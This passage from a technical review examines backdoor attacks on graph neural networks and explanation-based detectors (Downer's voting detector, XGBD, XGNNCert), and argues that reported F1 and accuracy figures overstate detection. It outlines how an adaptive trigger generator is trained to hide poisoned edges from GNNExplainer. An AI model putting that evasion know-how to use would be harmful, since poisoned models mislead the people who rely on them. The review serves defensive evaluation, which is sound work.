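GEAttack produced the chosen label for at least 99% of its victims, compared with 52% to 64% for random edges. Its advantage over Nettack in evading the explainer is clear only on ACM. In the other three rows, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. GNNExplainer was also poor at detecting adversarial edges to begin with. On Cora it ranked FGA-T's edges only a little higher than random ones, so there was little detection for GEAttack to evade.

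The simulated explainer is worth reusing for backdoors, but the success rates don't apply to them. Fan's attacker knows the finished model and picks edges for each victim separately, while a backdoor attacker has to poison the data before the model is trained.

### A generator of hidden edges

Downer's group adapted this objective to poisoned training sets. Their attacker trains a small network, the generator, to add edges to a graph one at a time. A simulated GNNExplainer explains a stand-in classifier's prediction for the changed graph, and the attacker adjusts the generator so that its edges get less weight. The attacker then poisons a dataset with the generator's edges, retrains the stand-in on it and repeats the process. The retraining corrects the mistake in least-important placement, because the explainer now works on a backdoored model. The generator's objective is to minimise

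Σ m(e)

over the edges it adds. Fan's first term is missing, so nothing rewards the generator for producing the target label. Edges with no influence on the model at all would satisfy this objective perfectly. Retraining works against that outcome, since the stand-in learns to connect whatever edges it sees in poisoned graphs with the target label, but the generator has no incentive to make the connection easy to learn.

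The generator adds the single edge it scores highest. This choice passes no gradient back to the network, and the published description also omits how training gets around this. The program presumably uses an approximation, and the strength of the attack depends on how good that approximation is. A comparison with an untrained generator would show how much the training achieved.

### What happened to detection

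The table compares F1 scores for Zhang's random triggers and the adaptive ones. Downer's scores again use the number of votes that worked best in each case.

| Dataset | Downer, random | Downer, adaptive | XGBD, random | XGBD, adaptive | Jiang and Li, random | Jiang and Li, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.809 | 0.723 | 0.608 | 0.392 | 0.537 | 0.569 |
| MUTAG | 0.911 | 0.859 | 0.789 | 0.481 | 0.421 | 0.680 |
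| AIDS | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.708 | 0.348 | 0.576 | 0.693 |
| PROTEINS | 0.908 | 0.744 | 0.631 | 0.195 | 0.544 | 0.503 |
| DBLP | 0.756 | 0.697 | 0.347 | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.704 | 0.680 | 0.566 | 0.247 | 0.435 | 0.475 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 0.883 | 0.804 | 0.705 | 0.535 | 0.814 | 0.571 |

Downer's detector had its lowest average score against the adaptive attack, out of the six kinds tested. It lost 16 points on the PROTEINS dataset and none on AIDS.

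XGBD fell much further, from 0.608 to 0.392, but most of that drop may come from the trigger's scattered edges rather than from evasion of the explainer. XGBD averaged only 0.450 against TRAP, which also changes individual edges but isn't designed to fool an explainer.

Detection with Jiang and Li's score improved on MUTAG, AIDS and IMDB-BINARY. This is the most puzzling result, because the score depends directly on the explanation that the attack tries to corrupt and so should have done worse. Perhaps the generator learned to hide edges from explanations of the stand-in model but not from those of the victim's model. Comparing the mask values of trigger edges on the final models, with and without the training, would test this directly.

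### Does evasion make the attack weaker?

An edge that strongly affects the prediction should be hard to keep out of an explanation, so a trigger hidden from the explainer should work less well. Downer's group measured attack success at two poisoning rates, along with their detector's best average F1 score.

| Attack | Success, 10% poisoned | Success, 20% poisoned | F1, 10% poisoned | F1, 20% poisoned |
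|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Least-important placement | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| TRAP | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The adaptive attack succeeded 13 to 21 points less often than least-important placement, so evasion seems to make the attack substantially less effective. Compared with random placement, though, it did four points better at one poisoning rate and five points worse at the other, which suggests that evasion doesn't reduce its success.

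These averages are not enough to settle the question. The main experiments included 93 configurations for the adaptive attack, 159 for least-important placement and 544 for random placement, and the mix of datasets, models and trigger sizes may differ between the three. The adaptive attack also became less successful when the share of poisoned graphs doubled, even though more poisoned examples should help an attacker. Differences of five or six points may therefore come from the mix of configurations. A fair test would train the same generator with and without the penalty on mask values and keep everything else fixed.

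The lower F1 could be a side effect of a weak attack, because Downer's detector works best against strong ones. But random triggers succeeded about as often as adaptive triggers and were still somewhat easier to detect, which suggests that the generator does help triggers evade detection. At a poisoning rate of 10%, however, the gap was only three points.

Fan's group varied the balance between the two aims. On Cora, GEAttack still succeeded every time with λ at 20 and 95% of the time with λ at 50, and raising λ further brought no more evasion. Evasion therefore reduced the attack's success only slightly, but the test conditions favored the attacker. The group counted only nodes that a basic attack had already fooled, and the attacker could double each target node's number of edges.

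### What the adaptive test left out

The generator trains against one explainer's edge mask, while Downer's detector takes seven measurements and counts votes. Two of the seven describe how GNNExplainer's loss falls from round to round, and these still worked well against the adaptive attack. Among adaptive cases with exactly two votes, each of the two accounted for 22% of the votes, compared with 14% if all seven had contributed equally. The attacker already has the loss curve from simulating the explainer, but the training objective doesn't include it, the model's confidence on the explanation, or the spread of node degrees. An attacker who trained against the whole detector would only need to keep the number of votes below the alarm threshold, even if some measurements still voted.

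Changing explainers might give the defender some protection, but nobody has tested this for backdoors. Downer's group tried PGExplainer and Captum with five of the seven measurements, but only against random triggers. The best F1 per dataset ranged from 0.61 to 0.83 with PGExplainer and from 0.59 to 0.77 with Captum.

They also had to leave out GTA, Xi's well-known attack, because of problems with its source code. They argue that detecting their own adaptive triggers shows robustness against optimised attacks in general. That doesn't follow, because GTA trains its triggers to have a strong effect on the model, while the adaptive generator trains its triggers to get low mask values. In Guan's experiments, GTA was also harder for XGBD to detect than Zhang's attack.

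The average of 0.723 is best read as an upper limit, because it comes from a single adaptive attack designed by the people who built the detector, and a better attack would lower it.

### Replacing an explanation with a few edges

Explanations of GNNs are also easy to change when there is no backdoor. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) allowed an attacker two edge changes per graph. The attacker knows the explainer's loss and the explanation it returned, but not its internal settings. The attacker must keep the prediction the same and the distribution of node degrees almost the same, and may not delete edges in the explanation. The table shows the share of the original explanation that disappeared.

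| Explainer | MUTAG, random changes | MUTAG, attack | OGBN-Products, random changes | OGBN-Products, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 35% | 65% | 21% | 42% |
| PGExplainer | 45% | 65% | 8% | 36% |
| GSAT | 26% | 70% | 12% | 32% |

Some of the GNNExplainer result is noise. In *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran GNNExplainer five times on unchanged graphs, and 37% to 77% of the explanation's edges differed between runs, depending on the dataset. The 2024 attack also tries several combinations of added and deleted edges and keeps the one that changes the explanation most. Because the explanations vary between runs, picking the largest change inflates the figure even if the edits have no effect.

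Tests on other explainers are better evidence, because the attacker did not use their output to choose the changes. On MUTAG, the attack's edges displaced 35% to 54% of the explanation for four explainers of different types, compared with 11% to 18% for random changes. Checking the graphs for odd structure didn't help the defender. The changed graphs were more than 95% similar to the originals by two standard measures.

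In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) used synthetic graphs with known correct explanations and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and PGExplainer. On one dataset, changing an average of 5.6 edges per node lowered the overlap between PGExplainer's explanation and the correct one from 0.641 to 0.375, while only 0.2% of the predicted labels changed. Fifteen random edge changes had almost no effect.

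In a single run on the same dataset, edges chosen against PGExplainer also lowered GNNExplainer's overlap from 0.711 to 0.397 and SubgraphX's from 0.532 to 0.375. Jiang and Li's detector and E-SAGE rely on integrated gradients, which scored 0.134 before the attack. Randomly chosen edges scored higher, at 0.170, so the experiment gives no useful evidence about how the attack affects integrated gradients.

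Both attacks change the explanation of a prediction without changing the prediction. A backdoor attacker could in principle add decoy edges to a graph that already carries a trigger, keeping the target label but pushing the trigger out of the explanation. Neither paper tests this, and it would probably be harder for two reasons. The attack by Li, Geisler and colleagues worked less well on predictions with a probability above 0.9, and a strong backdoor produces very confident predictions. Also, if the decoys are in the training graphs, the model may learn them as part of the trigger, and a good explainer would then highlight them too.

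The second difficulty disappears once training is over, so detectors that screen inputs to a deployed model seem more vulnerable to decoys than filters that screen training sets.

### Backdoors that come with their own explanation

Researchers have built backdoors for image models that control the explanation as well as the prediction. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) shows that explainers clearly pick out the trigger patch in an ordinary backdoored model. It also introduces a "full-disguise" attack, in which the trigger changes the prediction but the explanation looks the same as it does without the trigger. In a "red-herring" attack, the trigger also changes the explanation, to draw attention away from the changed prediction. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) covers both attacks.

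These attacks require much more control than poisoning does. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) describes an attacker who fine-tunes the model itself on triggered examples, specifying the label and explanation each should produce. The threat would carry over most directly to someone who downloads a trained GNN and screens its inputs with an explainer. If a defender instead filters a training set and trains a new model on it, the attacker has no chance to adjust that model's explanations.

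Even if a trigger is perfectly hidden from the explainer, the model's prediction still depends on it, so RIGBD's random edge dropping should still detect that dependence.

### Explanations with a guarantee

One defense against these attacks is an explainer whose output provably cannot change much, such as XGNNCert (Li and colleagues, 2025). XGNNCert works on whole graphs and wraps around an existing classifier and explainer.

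1. A hash function assigns every possible pair of nodes to one of 70 groups, whether or not an edge joins the pair.
2. XGNNCert builds 70 new graphs. Each contains the real edges of one group, plus filler, which consists of every possible edge from about 30% of the other groups.
3. The classifier labels each new graph, and the majority label becomes the prediction.
4. The explainer scores the edges in each new graph that got the majority label. An edge earns a vote whenever it ranks in the top 30%, and the real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

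Without the filler, each new graph has too few edges to explain. On synthetic graphs that contain a house pattern, explanation accuracy was 0.73 with the filler and 0.05 without it.

The filler does not depend on the real edges, so changing one real edge alters only one of the 70 graphs. M changes can take at most M votes from one candidate and give M to another, which narrows the gap between them by at most 2M. Suppose the predicted class has 45 votes and the other class has 25. The gap is 20, so the prediction is safe against nine changes. Suppose the explanation has six edges and the defender wants at least two to remain in it. To defeat this, five outside edges would have to overtake the explanation's second-strongest edge. If that edge has 40 votes and the fifth-strongest outside edge has 27, the gap is 13, so the explanation is safe against six changes. The prediction and the explanation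 must both hold, so the guarantee covers any six changes to this graph.

On the house graphs, the guarantee covered 6.2 changed edges on average. Up to that limit, the prediction stays the same and at least two of the house's six edges remain in the explanation. That is a lot of changes for graphs with about 16 edges, but the guarantee for the explanation is weak, since the other four edges may all be different. When the 2024 attack changed two edges, between 0% and 7% of the explanation changed, much less than the guarantee allows. The figure for V-InfoR, an earlier defence without a guarantee, was 48% to 84%.

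Even without an attack, the protection lowered the accuracy of PGExplainer's explanations from 0.55 to 0.47 on a set of molecules with benzene rings. It also requires running the explainer 70 times, which would take about 67 seconds per MUTAG molecule at the speed Guan's group measured for PGExplainer. Li and colleagues left GNNExplainer, which Downer's full detector needs, out of their main tests because it is unstable.

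A stable explanation does not necessarily reveal a trigger. The guarantee compares the explanations of a graph and a slightly changed copy, and the prediction cannot change within the number of edge changes it covers. A trigger that changes the prediction must therefore alter more edges than that, so the guarantee never applies between a clean graph and its successfully triggered version. It can help when a graph already contains the trigger and the explanation includes it, because a few decoy edges cannot then push the whole trigger out of the explanation. But if the explainer has missed the trigger, the guarantee applies equally to the wrong explanation.

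The way XGNNCert divides the graph makes a miss more likely. A graph with 16 edges can fill at most 16 of the 70 groups, so at least 54 of the new graphs contain only filler and would be the same whatever edges the real graph had. A trigger's six edges usually fall into six different groups, and hardly any of the new graphs contain the complete pattern. Much of the stability comes from votes that don't depend on the graph's structure, even though the trigger is part of that structure.

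The guarantee also treats the trained classifier and explainer as fixed. Li and colleagues train their explainer on clean graphs, which a defender with a suspect training set may not have. Poisoned data could distort both the classifier and the explainer before the voting starts.

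## What the reported detection rates establish

Most published detection rates are optimistic because they come from attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector. Some are also hard to interpret because a detector that flagged either nothing or everything would have scored about as well on the same test.

### Accuracy when nine graphs in ten are clean

Guan and colleagues poisoned 10% of their training graphs, so a detector that flags nothing has an accuracy of 0.90. XGBD, which tests whether a small explanation alone reproduces the prediction, had an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.98. The other detectors mostly scored close to 0.90.

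One of those competing methods, activation clustering, sorts the graphs into two groups by the model's internal activations and flags the smaller group. If that group holds more than 15% of the graphs, the method labels every graph clean. Its accuracy was between 0.88 and 0.93 in all nine tests, which is what one would expect if it often labeled every graph clean.

Accuracy can also understate detection. ABL, which flags the 10% of graphs with the lowest early loss, scored below 0.90 in eight of the nine tests, which is below the score for flagging no graphs. But at that flagging rate, an accuracy of 0.89 means catching about 45% of the triggers, with more than four times the precision of random selection.

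At this poisoning rate, accuracy exceeds 0.90 only by as much as caught triggers outnumber false alarms. XGBD's accuracy against Zhang's random triggers on AIDS was 0.93, a surplus of three per 100 graphs. It could have caught three of the ten triggers with no false alarms, or all ten with seven false alarms. The AUC of 0.78 rules out the better end of this range, because catching all ten with seven false alarms would require an AUC of at least 0.92. XGBD therefore caught somewhere between three and eight of every ten triggers. (Both figures are averages over several runs, so these limits are approximate.)

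Accuracy is also a poor guide to how XGBD's threshold affects detection, because it can stay flat while the number of triggers caught falls sharply. Guan's group report stable accuracy on all three datasets for a wide range of loss thresholds below 0.01. But as the threshold gets stricter, XGBD flags fewer graphs and its accuracy tends towards 0.90 instead of collapsing. The stable accuracy therefore doesn't show that a defender could safely pick any threshold in that range. The group also chose the default threshold knowing that the losses on triggered graphs in these datasets were close to zero and those on clean graphs much larger, which a defender wouldn't know.

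XGBD's AUCs of 0.94 on MUTAG and 0.96 on ENZYMES are still meaningful evidence, because they are far above chance and a detector cannot get a high AUC by flagging nothing. The accuracy figures add much less to this evidence than they appear to.

### How many of the scored graphs carried a trigger

Downer and colleagues report F1 instead of accuracy, but F1 can reward a detector for flagging everything. If a share p of the graphs carry a trigger, flagging every graph gives

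F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

which is 0.33 when p is 20%, 0.67 when it is half and 0.95 when it is 90%.

Downer's group poisoned 20% of the training graphs, but that need not be the share among the graphs they scored. Their own results make it possible to estimate the second figure. When the detector requires all seven measurements to vote, it flags almost nothing, and in the earlier version of the paper F1 for random triggers fell to 0.017. A detector that flags nothing is right about every clean graph and wrong about every triggered one, so its accuracy equals the share of clean graphs. Applied to the published tables, this gives:

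| | Random triggers | Clean-label triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of scored graphs with a trigger | 47% | 88% |
| F1 from flagging everything | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Reported average F1 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

These calculations are rough because they use averages over many attack configurations. The earlier version still supports the main point. It describes scoring a subset of the training data, and its plotted examples use 30 clean and 30 triggered training graphs. It also reports an average F1 of 0.718 for random triggers when one vote is enough to flag a graph. That score would be nearly impossible if 20% of the graphs were triggered. Each threshold leaves about a quarter of clean graphs on the suspicious side, so a one-vote rule flags at least that many, and even a detector that caught every trigger could score no more than 0.67.

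The share of graphs with triggers probably varied between datasets. On MUTAG, the one-vote rule scored only 0.555, less than flagging every graph would score if 47% had triggers. Unless that rule missed many triggers, the share on MUTAG was at most about 38%. A lower share would make the detector's best score on MUTAG, 0.91, more impressive than the same score on the other datasets.

The detector works on random triggers. Its F1 of 0.81 at a base rate of 47% means it caught at least 68% of the triggers and wrongly flagged at most 42% of the clean graphs.

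The clean-label F1 score of 0.83 does not distinguish a good detector from random guessing. Flagging 79% of the graphs at random would give the same score, as would catching 71% of the triggers with no false alarms. The test included so few clean graphs that F1 hardly depends on how the detector treats them. When Downer's group loosened the thresholds to the median of the clean values, the clean-label score rose to 0.933, about what flagging every graph would achieve.

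*Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (2025) argues that existing defences cannot deal with clean-label attacks or in-distribution triggers. Downer's average of 0.83 is too ambiguous to serve as a counterexample for whole graphs.

For the other four attacks, solving the formula for p shows that flagging everything would match the reported F1 score if the proportion of triggers were F1 / (2 − F1).

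| Attack | Average F1 | Share of triggers at which flagging everything does as well |
|---|---|---|
| Least-important placement | 0.80 | 66% |
| TRAP | 0.79 | 65% |
| Motifs | 0.74 | 59% |
| Adaptive | 0.72 | 57% |

If about half the scored graphs had triggers, as with random triggers, all four results are better than the trivial detector's, though the last two are better by less than 0.1. None of the four is better if the proportion of graphs with triggers was closer to the clean-label one.

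In the earlier version, the one-vote rule scored 0.694 against the adaptive attack. If nearly every triggered graph gets at least one vote, flagging every graph cannot score higher than that. The detector's best average was 0.727, so it did better than flagging everything, but possibly not by much. The motif result is more doubtful than it first appears. F1 rose from 0.74 to 0.80 when the thresholds became more lenient. Weak triggers could explain this, but so could a test set in which most graphs carried a trigger, because flagging more graphs then nearly always raises F1.

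The base rate also affects the comparison with the older detectors. Against random triggers, XGBD averaged an F1 of 0.608 and Jiang and Li's score averaged 0.537. If Downer's group scored all three methods on the same graphs, which seems likely, flagging every graph would have earned about 0.64, more than either older method. At a base rate of 20%, it would have earned only 0.33. The older methods may still have detected some triggers, because a cautious detector with few false alarms can also score below 0.64, but their average F1 is no evidence that they worked.

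### False alarms from the voting rule

Usually, far fewer than half of the graphs a defender checks contain a trigger. The detector's usefulness then depends on how many clean graphs it flags. The next table is based on three assumptions: the seven measurements are independent, each flags a quarter of clean graphs, and, generously, the detector catches every trigger.

| Votes required | Clean graphs flagged | Precision, 20% triggered | Precision, 1% triggered |
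|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.51 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 7% | 0.78 | 0.125 |

Downer's group acknowledge that a one-vote rule finds many triggers but produces more false positives. In the earlier version, they concluded that a two-vote rule generalises well across attacks and datasets. By this arithmetic, a two-vote rule flags more than half of all clean graphs. In a set of 10,000 graphs with 100 triggers, it would produce about 5,500 false positives.

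In practice the measurements are correlated, which concentrates the votes on fewer clean graphs. If all seven always agreed, a quarter of clean graphs would get seven votes and the rest would get none, so the false alarm rate would be 25% however many votes the defender required. Correlation therefore lowers the false alarm rate of the one-vote rule but raises that of the four-vote rule. At a base rate of 1%, full agreement would reduce the four-vote rule's precision from 0.125 to about 0.04. The three-vote rule's false alarm rate would barely change, from 24% with independent measurements to 25% with full agreement.

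The published results suggest that the measurements are partly correlated. For random triggers, the one-vote rule had an accuracy of 0.667. If 47% of the graphs had triggers and the rule caught all of them, the other 20 points of accuracy came from clean graphs that it correctly left unflagged. Those were 37% of the clean graphs, so it flagged the other 63%. If it missed any triggers, it must have flagged fewer clean graphs. The false alarm rate was therefore at most about 63%, well below the 87% expected from independent measurements. This correlation helps a defender who requires one vote, but it suggests that the 7% in the last row is too low.

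A hypothetical detector that catches 86% of triggers and wrongly flags 24% of clean graphs illustrates how much the base rate alone can change a result. These rates are consistent with the reported average for random triggers.

| Share of graphs with a trigger | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The detector is equally good in every row.

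How much these false positives matter depends on what the defender does next. Someone filtering a large training set may be willing to lose a quarter of the clean graphs. But a molecule whose class depends on one small group of atoms has an explanation that resembles a trigger's, so the filter could remove exactly the examples from which a model would learn about that group. False positives are a bigger problem for an investigator trying to establish whether anyone has tampered with the data, because the same rule flags about 2,400 of 10,000 graphs when there is no attack.

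Counting the flags doesn't reveal the attack either. In the example, 100 triggered graphs add only about 60 flags to those 2,400, and the thresholds are far too imprecise to make that difference noticeable. With 50 validation graphs, the true share of clean graphs beyond a 75th percentile threshold typically differs from 25% by about six percentage points. If all seven thresholds were off by that much in the same direction, the three-vote rule would flag 13% or 38% of clean graphs instead of 24%.

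XGBD might do better here because its threshold is much stricter. But if 1% of all graphs carried a trigger, about half of the graphs it flagged would be clean, even if it caught every trigger and wrongly flagged only 1% of clean graphs, which is about the rate in Guan's unusually clear loss plot.

### From small benchmarks to real data

The benchmark graphs are small. The average graph has between 10 and 39 nodes in the five datasets of Downer's earlier version, and XGBD's largest graphs average 33. Finding a four-node trigger among 18 atoms is much easier than finding one in a network of thousands of accounts, where many more clean subgraphs could look suspicious by chance.

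The datasets are also small. MUTAG has 188 graphs, so at a poisoning rate of 10% a test includes at most 19 triggers. If a detector catches 15 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 57% to 91%. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise from training and trigger placement, but the runs still reuse the same molecules.

Downer's method also needs clean graphs that the defender can trust. The group says 20 are enough, but a defender may have no way to confirm that any graph is clean. With 20 graphs, the typical error in each threshold also grows to about nine percentage points.

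*GraphProt* (2025) raises a different practical objection, that a defender may be unable to run an explainer that needs the model's gradients. Many organisations pay an outside company to train and host a model, and privacy rules or trade secrets may limit them to submitting graphs and reading the predictions. GraphProt instead removes unusual nodes by clustering, samples many subgraphs of the input and takes a majority vote over the model's predictions. The objection is sound for Jiang and Li's detector, which screens inputs to a deployed model, but much weaker for XGBD and Downer's detector, which filter training data. A defender who holds that data can train a private model and run any explainer on it.

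Downer's group adjusted their classifiers to the dataset and the attack, using 2 to 4 layers, 16 to 256 hidden dimensions and 150 to 600 rounds of training. Some adjustment to the data is normal, but a defender cannot adjust a classifier to an unknown attack. Downer's group also chose the number of votes after seeing the results, which a defender could not do either. This choice matters a great deal, because if the measurements are independent, the false alarm rate falls from 56% to 7% across the recommended range of two to four votes. Even on the most favourable dataset, the clean-label score was 0.884, lower than the 0.94 that flagging everything would score on the average clean-label mix.

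Independent replication is scarce. The groups that reran Jiang and Li's score and XGBD were all promoting rival methods. Downer's detector has had even less outside scrutiny. *GraphProt* and *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* both discuss it as earlier work, but the detection rates quoted for it come from the group that built it. There is little technical reason not to replicate XGBD, at least, because Guan's group have released their code.

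### What a convincing test would report

In a convincing test, researchers would report how many clean and triggered graphs the detector scored, how they selected those graphs, and how many of each kind the detector flagged. Readers could then calculate precision for any base rate they consider realistic. The researchers would also include datasets with no trigger, since a defender will often be examining such a dataset.

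The researchers would fix every setting before looking at the results. For example, they could choose the number of votes using five of the six attacks, report the score on the sixth, and repeat this with each attack held out in turn. The main result would be the share of triggers caught at a low false alarm rate, such as 1% or 0.1%.

Measuring a low false alarm rate takes many clean graphs. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean graphs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). If 1% of graphs contain a trigger, a detector that catches 90% of them needs a false alarm rate of about 0.1% for nine in ten of its flags to be right. Confirming that rate takes about 3,000 clean graphs, even if the detector flags none of them. DBLP, with 5,000 graphs, is large enough, but MUTAG, AIDS, PROTEINS and IMDB-BINARY are too small.

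The comparison should include trivial detectors and low-compute detectors that use no explainer, such as those based on the spread of node degrees or the loss early in training. If counting edges works as well as explaining a prediction, the explainer is not what makes the detector effective. Researchers should also remove the flagged graphs, retrain the model and measure the attack success rate again, because a detector with a high F1 can still miss enough triggers for the model to learn the backdoor.

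Finally, the test needs attackers who know the whole detector and train against its actual alarm rule. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li and colleagues call for adversarial evaluation of new explainers, and the case is at least as strong for detectors built on them. As a precedent for wider testing, Yu's (2025) presentation on DShield, a defence for node classification, lists tests with five adaptive attacks and six trigger sizes. An outside group could run the explanation-based detectors through a similar set of attacks and publish the poisoned datasets so that others can check the counts.
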